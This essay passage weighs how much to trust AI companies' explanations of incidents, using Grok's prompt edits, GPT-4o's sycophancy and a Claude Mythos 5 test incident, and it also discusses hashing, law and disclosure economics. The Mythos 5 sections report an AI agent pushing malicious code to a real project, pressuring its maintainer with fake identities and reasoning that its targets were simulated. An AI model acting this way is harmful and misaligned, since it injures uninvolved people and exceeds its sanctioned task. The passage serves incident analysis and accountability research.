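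The timing also weakens xAI's July account. Mowshowitz described a gradual decline after the upgrade, from partisan answers about Democrats to claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood, and then to Hitler. xAI blamed a code update that went live only on the night of July 7, so the update cannot explain earlier replies. Those might have come from the upgrade, which Musk had publicly celebrated and nobody at xAI has called unauthorized.

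There is also evidence that the published prompts do not fully explain Grok's behavior. When Nolan's colleagues at Fortune asked Grok the February question after xAI had removed the instruction, it answered, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation." By April, tests reported by The Decoder found that Grok's answers to such questions had become softer, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a request for more openness about such controls. The tests do not prove that xAI was protecting Musk, since different search results or an ordinary model update could also have softened the answers. But they give outsiders a reason not to rely on the published prompt alone to rule out interference by xAI.

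The controls that xAI promised in May did not prevent Grok's bad replies in July. The review of prompt changes may have worked as designed, because xAI said that the July instructions came in through a code update. If so, the review did not cover every way of changing Grok's instructions. The monitoring team is harder to excuse, because by xAI's own timeline the company took at least three hours to stop the bad replies after noticing them. xAI said that it noticed them "on the morning of July 8", and an update that went live at 11 PM and lasted 16 hours would have ended at about 3 PM.

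DiResta had wondered whether publishing the prompts would be "transparency theater". xAI did publish them, and outsiders used them to examine the July incident. But xAI later stopped updating the collection, despite promising to let people review every change.

The repairs xAI announced in July 2025 have not ended this kind of trouble either. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok repeated inflammatory text from user profiles, falsely accused Musk of a crime and called for his assassination. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read. It may well be what happened, but that explanation came from Grok itself and is not a root-cause account from xAI. Whatever the exact cause, Grok was again repeating hostile text written by X users, a year after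 xAI said it had fixed a fault of that kind.

### Whether carelessness explains it better

A badly run company could have produced much the same record without its leaders ordering anything. xAI was rushing. According to Nolan, the company had built Grok 3 about a year after starting from scratch, a pace that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called "unprecedented". In Babuschkin's own account of the February edit, one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval. He responded by praising the openness of the prompts, but that helps users notice a bad edit only after it is live. If xAI did little to tighten its controls after February, another unapproved edit in May was not much of a coincidence.

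Other evidence suggests weak management at xAI. Platformer noted that in May xAI had missed its own deadline for publishing a safety framework. In July, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025) reported that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories had called xAI's culture "reckless" and "completely irresponsible". The researchers worked for competitors, but their criticism makes xAI's claim that it made a mistake more believable.

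The results were also too clumsy to look like a careful plan. Golbeck thought that whoever had inserted the white genocide response had bungled it, so that Grok gave it far more often than intended. Many of the replies told users that the claim was disputed. In July, nobody at xAI stood to gain from a bot that called itself MechaHitler. Mowshowitz spoke of enemy action, but he was sure that Musk had not wanted this and would have prevented it if he had known. He mostly distrusted xAI's competence and its crude attempts to push Grok's politics in a particular direction. He also wrote before xAI had published its explanation, so when he doubted that a single line could have caused the posts, he meant the "politically incorrect" instruction, not the three lines that xAI later blamed.

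Grok can also favor Musk without anyone telling it to. In a July 15 statement republished by Willison, xAI said that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it would reason that it had no opinions and search for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. Reporters at TechCrunch and elsewhere had already found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts when asked about controversial subjects, so in this case xAI was explaining behavior that outsiders had seen in a model they could still use.

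Carelessness is therefore a good explanation for why the incidents kept happening, and probably the best one for July. It is a weaker explanation for why both edits attributed to individuals helped Musk, since ordinary mistakes should sometimes work against him. Two edits are too few to establish a pattern, and employees eager to please Musk could have made both without an order from him. In that case, he gave no instruction but still ran a company where people thought such edits would be welcome. Babuschkin described the February employee in similar terms, saying the employee "thought it would help".

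Carelessness also makes xAI's investigations harder to rely on. A company that lets people change a public chatbot without review may not keep good enough records to know who asked for a change, even if it honestly tries to find out. In July 2025, a bipartisan group of lawmakers asked xAI whether its tests before the May 14 and July 4 updates had shown any signs of antisemitism and, if so, why it had gone ahead (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). In a letter answering a different group, Lim said that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before every update and that the July bug had "deviated sharply" from its usual processes. That could mean that the tests missed the problem or that nobody ran them.

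## Why others withhold judgment until outsiders can investigate

People who provisionally believe OpenAI and people who distrust xAI are both judging the company, because they cannot examine the evidence. A third group treats a root-cause account as a hypothesis and would rather wait for someone outside the company to test it before calling it true or false.

The best argument for waiting is that much of the missing evidence may still exist. OpenAI may have kept the April 25 weights, the training records and the messages in which staff approved the update. If so, it could show them to an investigator now, but it has little reason to share them if outsiders accept a plausible explanation without them.

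A developer's first explanation can also change after further investigation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It described them as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September, after replaying the incidents and studying the models' internal activity, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

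Anthropic's first search was incomplete as well. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. Staff found a fourth incident in that batch only after they began assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents. Anthropic published quickly in July and its explanation was partly wrong, but nothing suggests that it was dishonest. OpenAI wrote its longer account of GPT-4o at least as hurriedly, four days after it began the rollback.

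### The questions Georgetown left open

Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, compared OpenAI's statements with its actions. It found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its promised fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Outsiders therefore could not know whether the company had done what it promised.

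The brief ends by asking OpenAI who approved the April 25 update and through what process, how the update scored on the company's internal safety tests compared with earlier models, and what score it needed for release. It also asks exactly what OpenAI changed in the model and its training data after the rollback, and how it checked that the changes worked. The remaining questions are about what the company had known about sycophancy beforehand, what testers and users had reported, and how OpenAI had told people that they had received sycophantic replies.

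Most of these questions have short answers that should already be in OpenAI's files, such as a name, a score or a test report. OpenAI could answer them without releasing any weights.

The Georgetown Law brief is less cautious about what caused the flattery. It presents as fact that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", and it quotes OpenAI's statement about the weakened main reward without the words "we believe". It also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". That would make the prompt at least partly at fault, and the brief does not reconcile this with the explanation about rewards. None of its questions is about which April change OpenAI could have left out to prevent the flattery. Both the cause and the fixes rest on OpenAI's word, so anyone who withholds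 judgment about the fixes should also withhold it about the cause.

### How AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had far better access when it investigated Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic deployed in June 2026. In late July, AISI was testing how well seven models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against misuse.

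According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test, then used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

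One possible cause was that some of the test's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, leaving Mythos 5 no permitted way to finish. AISI could see from its records of every run that this was at most part of the explanation, because the model had misbehaved in some runs even with correct instructions. Another possibility was that the model had mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character, since it had called the people it was targeting "personas".

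Working for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from it. The researchers produced and edited such a summary for the point when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of its task. A simulator with no internet connection supplied realistic results for whatever the model tried to do, so nothing reached a real person.

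The researchers used 16 edits to change the information Mythos 5 had. Each edit suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real human unconnected with the test or that the model was on the real internet. The researchers tried nine different numbers of edits, from none to all 16, with 25 runs for each. In every run they recorded whether the model continued the attack, counting preparation as continuing. Separately, they recorded whether it answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

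With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. In these replays, the corrections changed the model's answers but not its actions. The drop to 3 in 25 shows that the replay could detect an effect. Mythos 5 usually followed a direct prohibition, but it did not act on facts that should have led it to the same conclusion.

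Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date as suspicious because the year was 2026, although that was the correct year. All the bad reasons supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and thought the motive was probably to complete the task.

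Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

They then ran a wider test with 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated party in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. None of the other six models did so in more than 8%.

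### What Anthropic's own assessment added

Anthropic and AISI both published their analyses on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 affected real people or organizations. The two teams ran different experiments, but they discussed their findings as they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

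Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports what happened when Anthropic replayed the worst run from several points. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%.

AISI, by contrast, found that information about real people made no difference, but it started its replays when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the code. When Anthropic started from the middle or late stages of the attack, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Both teams therefore found that such evidence did little once the attack was under way. Anthropic proposed that the model had built up a kind of "momentum" by then. Its early replays suggest that the same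 concern could have prevented most attacks if it had come up sooner.

Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer Claude models attacked much less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought better alignment training might have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognized the test. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered whether its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. That difference is a specific reason to doubt the training explanation, which is the more flattering one for Anthropic.

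Only Anthropic could study the training. In its September assessment of the earlier incidents, Anthropic searched its training data and records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The bias had not increased during reinforcement learning, and adding more alignment exercises reduced it. AISI suspected that training had favored models that reason their way toward finishing a task, but Järviniemi and colleagues called their evidence for this "relatively indirect" because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

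This limitation would matter even more for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's explanation is about training rewards. An investigator with the April 25 weights could measure the flattery precisely and still not know which reward had produced it.

### Where a replay can mislead

Even AISI's replays without any added facts differed from the original event. The summary Mythos 5 wrote for itself had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and AISI replaced these with more neutral wording in all its experiments. This makes the continued attacks look worse for the model, but the replays cannot show how much the original wording contributed in July.

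The simulated environment may also have skewed the findings in either direction. A model that believes its environment is fake may attack more readily, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. In the wider test, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main replay analysis.

Rates also vary a lot with the scenario. In Anthropic's recreation of its earlier Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The two tests counted somewhat different things, but Mythos 5 did worst in both, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

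AISI also had a stake in how the incident was explained. It acknowledged that its own choices had helped cause the incident, and an investigation that emphasized the model's faults could have drawn attention away from faults in the test. AISI and Anthropic are both giving METR access for independent reviews, but such access still depends on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

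### What an investigator of a withdrawn version would need

AISI had records of the Mythos 5 runs and could still query the model. Someone investigating the withdrawn GPT-4o update or the July 2025 version of Grok would have to get equivalent records and model access from the developer.

| Evidence | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the April 25 version of GPT-4o beside its predecessor and measure how much more it flattered |
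| Exact prompt, with the time of every edit | Delete the three lines that xAI blamed in July, one at a time, and repeat the same questions |
| Software version and settings | Check that xAI's code update really brought back the old instructions |
| Logs, including memory and search results | Find out whether Grok's offensive replies began before the update of July 7 |
| Record of training changes | Retrain GPT-4o without the added user-feedback reward |
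| Approval records | See who requested Grok's May edit and who knew about it |

Some of these items are of limited use alone. For example, an investigator would learn much less from Grok's old prompt without the posts Grok was answering. An investigator with everything except the weights could still experiment on other models, but the results would be less certain.

### What a published hash can prove

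If a company produces an old file a year after an incident, outsiders need to know that it is the original. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, can help. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different code. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

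Suppose OpenAI had published the hash of its new GPT-4o weights on April 25, 2025, where it could not later change the entry. The hash would have revealed nothing useful about the weights. If OpenAI then gave an investigator a file in 2026, the investigator could compute that file's hash and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the file was the one hashed in 2025, not a better-behaved substitute.

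The company would need to do the same for the system prompt, the software and the settings, and to publish a new hash after each change. For example, a hash of GPT-4o's prompt from Friday, April 25, would not match the edited prompt in use on Monday. If a prompt is short, someone could guess its wording and test each guess against the hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and keeping that string for the investigator.

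A matching hash cannot prove that the preserved model was the one answering users. A company could hash one set of weights and deploy another, or leave out a version that only some users received. An investigator could partly check this by giving the preserved model questions that users asked at the time and comparing its answers with the originals. This would take many saved conversations, because a model often answers the same question differently.

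Hashing a log has a similar weakness. A hash can show that nobody altered the log afterward, but not that the log was complete or accurate when the company hashed it. If the company has deleted the log, outsiders cannot recover it from the hash.

### What the law now requires

The main rules for powerful models came too late for these incidents. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, two days after Grok praised Hitler. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

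The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. They must also analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, and keep the records for at least five years.

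This comes closer than the other rules to requiring a root-cause account backed by evidence. However, a serious incident means something like a death, serious harm to someone's health or disruption of critical infrastructure, so flattery would count only if it had led to harm of that kind. The reports go to officials, who don't have to publish them, and the code does not require a company to keep a withdrawn version in working order. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power, in force since August 2026, to demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

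SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only catastrophic harm, some cases in which stolen weights or loss of control lead to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's posts would have qualified. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this would not normally cover an inaccurate explanation of ordinary misbehavior.

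Lawsuits can give outsiders more evidence. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, people suing OpenAI over GPT-4o can request approval messages, test results and training records, and can question employees under oath. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalize it if it doesn't.

But discovery covers what is relevant to the plaintiffs' claims, which may not include the April 25 update. In one of the best-known cases, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. He died on April 11, two weeks before the update, so he used only earlier versions. Courts also often keep companies' internal documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees any of them.

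In the newest commitment, which is voluntary, six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3, 2026. The six include OpenAI and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Auditors may get to see approval records, but a review of current controls would not by itself reopen an incident from 2025.

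### Cost, privacy, security and delay

Storing a withdrawn model is cheap. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, but a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Investigating a model costs much more. AISI's six researchers used 2,250 runs to replay the Mythos 5 incident across ten models, and about 3,300 more for the wider test. Retraining a model without one part of its training would add to the cost. Companies could therefore preserve every deployed version and reserve full investigations for the most serious incidents, since investigating every strange reply would be excessive.

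Privacy is a stronger objection, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, and the obligation ended that September. But an investigator rarely needs everyone's conversations. Volunteers can donate theirs, or the company can search its logs and give the investigator only totals. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organization read the full Mythos 5 transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies.

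Handing out copies of the weights is a security risk, because other companies and governments might want to steal them. Investigators can instead run the old version on the developer's own servers, though they then need assurance that it is the right version. The Mythos 5 incident is more awkward for supporters of outside access, because it happened during an outside test. AISI had removed the filters and left the internet connected, and a maintainer who had never agreed to take part had to deal with the result. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI has since committed to running such tests offline until it has stronger controls.

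Withholding judgment about a cause doesn't mean delaying the repair, or even the first explanation. AISI published its investigation 87 days after it discovered the incident. ChatGPT's users could not have waited that long for a repair, and OpenAI was right to begin the rollback before anyone had established the cause. A company can also publish what it thinks happened within days, state how sure it is of each claim, preserve the evidence and revise the account later. Anthropic's July and September reports came fairly close to this.

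Withholding judgment is harder to defend when no investigation is coming. Nineteen months after OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, no outside investigator has published a test of the version it withdrew, and one may never appear. Meanwhile, people have to decide whether to use these products, regulate them or sue over them. Unverified explanations also vary in reliability, from almost certainly right to little better than a guess.

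## How much an uncheckable statement should change a belief

A company might publish the same explanation even if it were false. The explanation is still evidence if the company would have been less likely to publish it in that case.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is the fact that the company made its statement. It helps to express beliefs as odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1 and 75% becomes 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then needs only one multiplication:

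odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a change in training made a chatbot flatter people, and the company then publishes an account that blames this change. The company had an 80% chance of publishing the account if it is true, since it might have preferred to say nothing, and a 40% chance if it is false. The account was therefore twice as likely to be published if true, so the outsider's odds should move from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67% confidence.

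The 0.4 covers honest mistakes as well as lies. An honest company can still misidentify the cause, especially in the first week, so even someone who fully trusts OpenAI's good faith should have some doubt about its explanation of GPT-4o's misbehavior.

Suppose a company says an edit was unauthorized. If an employee did make the edit without permission, the company would say so with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If its leaders wanted the edit, they would be strongly tempted to say the same thing, and would do so with a probability of perhaps 0.7. The statement is therefore only about 1.29 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so an outsider who started at 50% should become about 56% confident that the edit was unauthorized.

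| Statement | Chance of it if true | Chance of it if false | Belief if the company makes it | Belief if the company doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical account of the cause | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 25% |
| Claim of unauthorized action | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |

The last column applies the same rule to a company that doesn't claim unauthorized action. The probability that a company doesn't make the claim is 0.1 if the claim would be true and 0.3 if it would be false. The ratio is one third, which lowers a belief of 50% to 25%. On these numbers, xAI could gain very little by saying in May 2025 that somebody had edited Grok's prompt without authorization, but it would have looked much worse if it hadn't said so.

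People can agree on a likelihood ratio and still disagree about the claim. If the ratio is 2, someone who started with a 20% belief in the technical account should move to 33%, while someone who started at 80% should move to 89%. This probably explains part of the argument about xAI. The company's critics had already seen one convenient explanation in February, so they started from a lower probability in May.

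A fact that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief in the claim. Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal neutral in *Good News and Bad News*. xAI dated the May edit to about 3:15 AM Pacific time, which led to jokes about how late Elon Musk stays up. Gizmodo worked out that it was 1:15 PM in Qatar, where Musk was arriving with President Trump. He was probably awake, but that would be just as likely if an employee had made the edit without telling him.

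### Counting one source several times

Suppose the outsider who reached 67% then finds an independent record, perhaps a user's dated copy of some replies, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 2 × 3 = 6 to 1, or about 86%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if, once we know whether the claim is true, the company's statement doesn't help us predict what the record contains. A copy a user saved before the company said anything meets this condition. A log the company chose to release alongside its account may not, because a company that would publish a false account might also choose a log to match. The log is still evidence, but its ratio should be lower than 3.

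A news story that repeats the company's explanation adds almost no evidence. Once xAI had posted about the May incident, reporters were going to cover the post whether it was true or false. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) is typical in taking its account of the cause from xAI's own post. Such a story would add more if the reporter had seen the edit or interviewed someone who knew who made it. Treating a company's statement and five such stories as six separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, when the probability should stay at about 67%.

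The press can report a source's claim accurately without knowing whether it is true. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents and found only two that conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline said that an agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Other outlets repeating that headline would not have made it more reliable.

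### When silence gives the answer away

Economists have studied what a listener should conclude when a better-informed speaker has something to gain. One result applies to speakers who can stay silent but cannot lie. Grossman (1981) explains it with a seller of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may leave the box unlabeled or put any true label on it, including a vague one such as "at least six". A seller with 100 apples will label the box, because buyers would otherwise pay less. Buyers then know that an unlabeled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will label it too. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, and so on. Only a seller with an empty box has no reason to label it, so buyers are right to assume that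 an unlabeled box is empty. They can also take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better. Someone reading a company's blog post is more like this second buyer.

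OpenAI gave no sycophancy scores for the two versions of GPT-4o, and xAI did not publish the May edit. Several of the assumptions behind the result fail in these cases, so it doesn't imply that outsiders should assume the worst about what the companies left out.

Grossman's argument depends most on buyers being able to check the label. The seller in his model offers guarantees that an objective party can verify after the sale. He sets aside claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because nobody can verify them. After a rollback, outsiders can't verify a score for the faulty version either. OpenAI would therefore have gained less from publishing a good score, so outsiders can infer less from its silence.

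Buyers also have to know that the seller has the answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have an advantage in diagnosing problems because they hold full documentation of their systems. But by May 2, OpenAI may not have finished the experiments that would have identified the cause. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows why this matters, using a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows that the product is bad can keep quiet and pass for one who doesn't know, so buyers can no longer tell from silence that the product is bad.

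Disclosure can also harm a developer for reasons unrelated to guilt. OpenAI's mix of rewards, for example, would interest its competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that can warn others of a dangerous capability only by revealing its research progress. In this model, more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they lose more when a rival speeds up. Ding studies warnings, not explanations of past faults, but a company could have the same reason to keep its training details secret.

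Audiences don't always become suspicious when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback about how it had misled them. The public gets very little such feedback about AI incidents, because the truth about a disputed cause may never come out.

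These exceptions excuse OpenAI more than xAI. OpenAI may not have known which training change was responsible, and publishing its reward weightings could have helped competitors. xAI must have known what the May edit said, and it was already publishing the prompts that replaced it. It could have published the edit too, and users could have compared it with the replies they had saved. Its silence is some evidence that the wording was embarrassing, though it doesn't show in what way.

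### What words alone can convey

Most claims in a root-cause account are closer to what economists call cheap talk, statements that a speaker can make without effort or penalty and that listeners cannot verify. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that cheap talk conveys nothing if every speaker wants the same reaction. A job applicant wants the employer to think he is skilled whether or not he is, so the employer learns nothing from hearing "I am skilled." Even when the two sides want the same thing, they can end up in a "babbling" equilibrium, where the speaker's words are unrelated to the truth and the listener sensibly ignores them.

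An uncheckable statement can be informative when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the speaker then reports only a rough range, and that more information can get through when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose a company's share of the blame for an incident is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The public wants to estimate it accurately. The company wants the public's estimate to be exactly 10 points too low, perhaps because a much lower estimate would make people angrier if the facts came out.

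Exact numbers will not work. If the public believed them, a company whose true number was 65 would report 55. The public would learn to add 10, companies would respond by subtracting 20, and the numbers would soon be meaningless.

Two vague words can work, though. Suppose the public understands "minor" to mean anything from 0 to 70 and "serious" to mean 70 to 100. Its best estimates are the midpoints, 35 and 85. A company at 65 would like an estimate of 55, which is nearer to 35, so it chooses "minor". A company at 80 would like 70, which is nearer to 85, so it admits the fault was serious. The boundary is at 70 because a company there would like an estimate of 60, halfway between 35 and 85.

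If the company wanted the estimate to be only 5 points too low, its statement could still distinguish three categories. If it wanted the estimate to be 25 or more points too low, the statement could not distinguish even two, and the public would learn nothing from it.

Laboratory experiments have supported the main idea. According to *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), participants passed on less information when their interests diverged more, but consistently more than the theory predicts. People seem to be somewhat more honest than they have to be, though this may not apply to a company statement that lawyers and executives have reviewed.

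OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery is better evidence about which technical change was responsible than about the company's motives. Whether the user-feedback reward or the memory change did more to cause the flattery made little difference to OpenAI's reputation, so the company had no obvious reason to distort that part. But it had a strong reason to prefer any explanation involving a training mishap to the suggestion that it had wanted people to become attached to ChatGPT.

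xAI's claim of unauthorized action resembles the job applicant's claim. Whoever was behind the edit, the company would have liked people to believe that its leaders were not. If talk were completely free, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. The slightly higher ratio in the earlier example has to come from something that makes lying costly.

### Reputation and the risk of exposure

A false statement can harm the speaker if somebody exposes it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models cases between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, where how much the speaker reveals depends on how much the speaker loses by lying.

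As a rough calculation, suppose a false explanation is worth $10 million to a company and being caught would cost it $50 million. The lie pays if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A rollback reduces that chance for claims about mechanism. Even if later research contradicts the company, it can say it made an honest mistake, particularly if it called its account an "early assessment". Such hedges are some evidence of honesty, since they tell readers how unsure the company is, but they also reduce the penalty for being wrong.

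A company takes a bigger risk when it lies about whether an edit was authorized, because several people may know who asked for it. Any of them could leave the company, talk to a reporter or have to testify. The person who made the edit can also contradict a company that blames them. These risks are a reason to give xAI's claim some credit, even though xAI had more to gain from it.

Reputation encourages honesty only when a company has a reputation to lose and expects people to discover its lies. OpenAI sells to businesses that need to believe what it tells them about its models. xAI does too, but by July many of its critics already disbelieved it, so another doubtful statement would have done less damage to its reputation with them. But xAI's head of legal affairs repeated the July explanation in a letter to members of Congress, where a false statement was riskier than in a post on X. The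 letter wasn't an independent source, but it deserves slightly more weight than a press release with the same wording.

### Admissions, technical detail and speed

Readers who can't check an explanation often judge it by how trustworthy it looks, and companies know this. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can win more users with cues of trustworthiness than with information users can verify. The paper is about the output of AI products, but companies have a similar incentive when they explain what went wrong.

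The most persuasive cue is an admission against the speaker's own interest. US courts generally exclude secondhand statements, but Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) (reproduced in a Lewis & Clark Law School class reading) makes an exception for statements so damaging that a reasonable person would make them only if they believed them to be true. If a statement exposes its speaker to criminal liability, it also needs corroboration before either side can use it in a criminal case.

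The Supreme Court limited this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police caught a man with cocaine in his car, and he admitted knowing about it but said it belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the self-incriminating parts of a confession do not make the other parts more credible. It warned, in the text published by FindLaw, that liars can be more convincing when they mix in some truth, particularly truth that makes them look bad.

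The same admission can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, because the likelihood ratios can differ. Take OpenAI's admission that it released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. A company whose testers had raised doubts might admit it with probability 0.6, whereas a company whose testers had raised none would hardly ever invent them, say with probability 0.02. The ratio is 30, so a reader who started at 50% should be about 97% sure that the testers had doubts. The admission is much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o's flattery was an accident or a bid to keep people using ChatGPT. A company that had made an honest mistake might admit to overruling its testers with probability 0.6, and one that had pursued engagement might do so with probability 0.5, because carelessness is the less damaging story. That ratio is 1.2, so the reader's belief that the flattery was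 an accident should rise only from 50% to about 55%.

Admissions can also require less candor than they seem to. A company that expects its staff to talk gives up little by confessing first. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when the cost of disclosure is uncertain, companies can systematically disclose unfavorable news. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI would have lost by keeping its testers' doubts secret, so they can't be sure how much candor the admission required.

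Technical detail is a weaker cue, because much of it would be the same whatever had gone wrong. In the description of training and testing that Willison welcomed in its post, OpenAI reported that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. This is useful to know, but it would have been equally true if a badly worded system prompt had been the cause.

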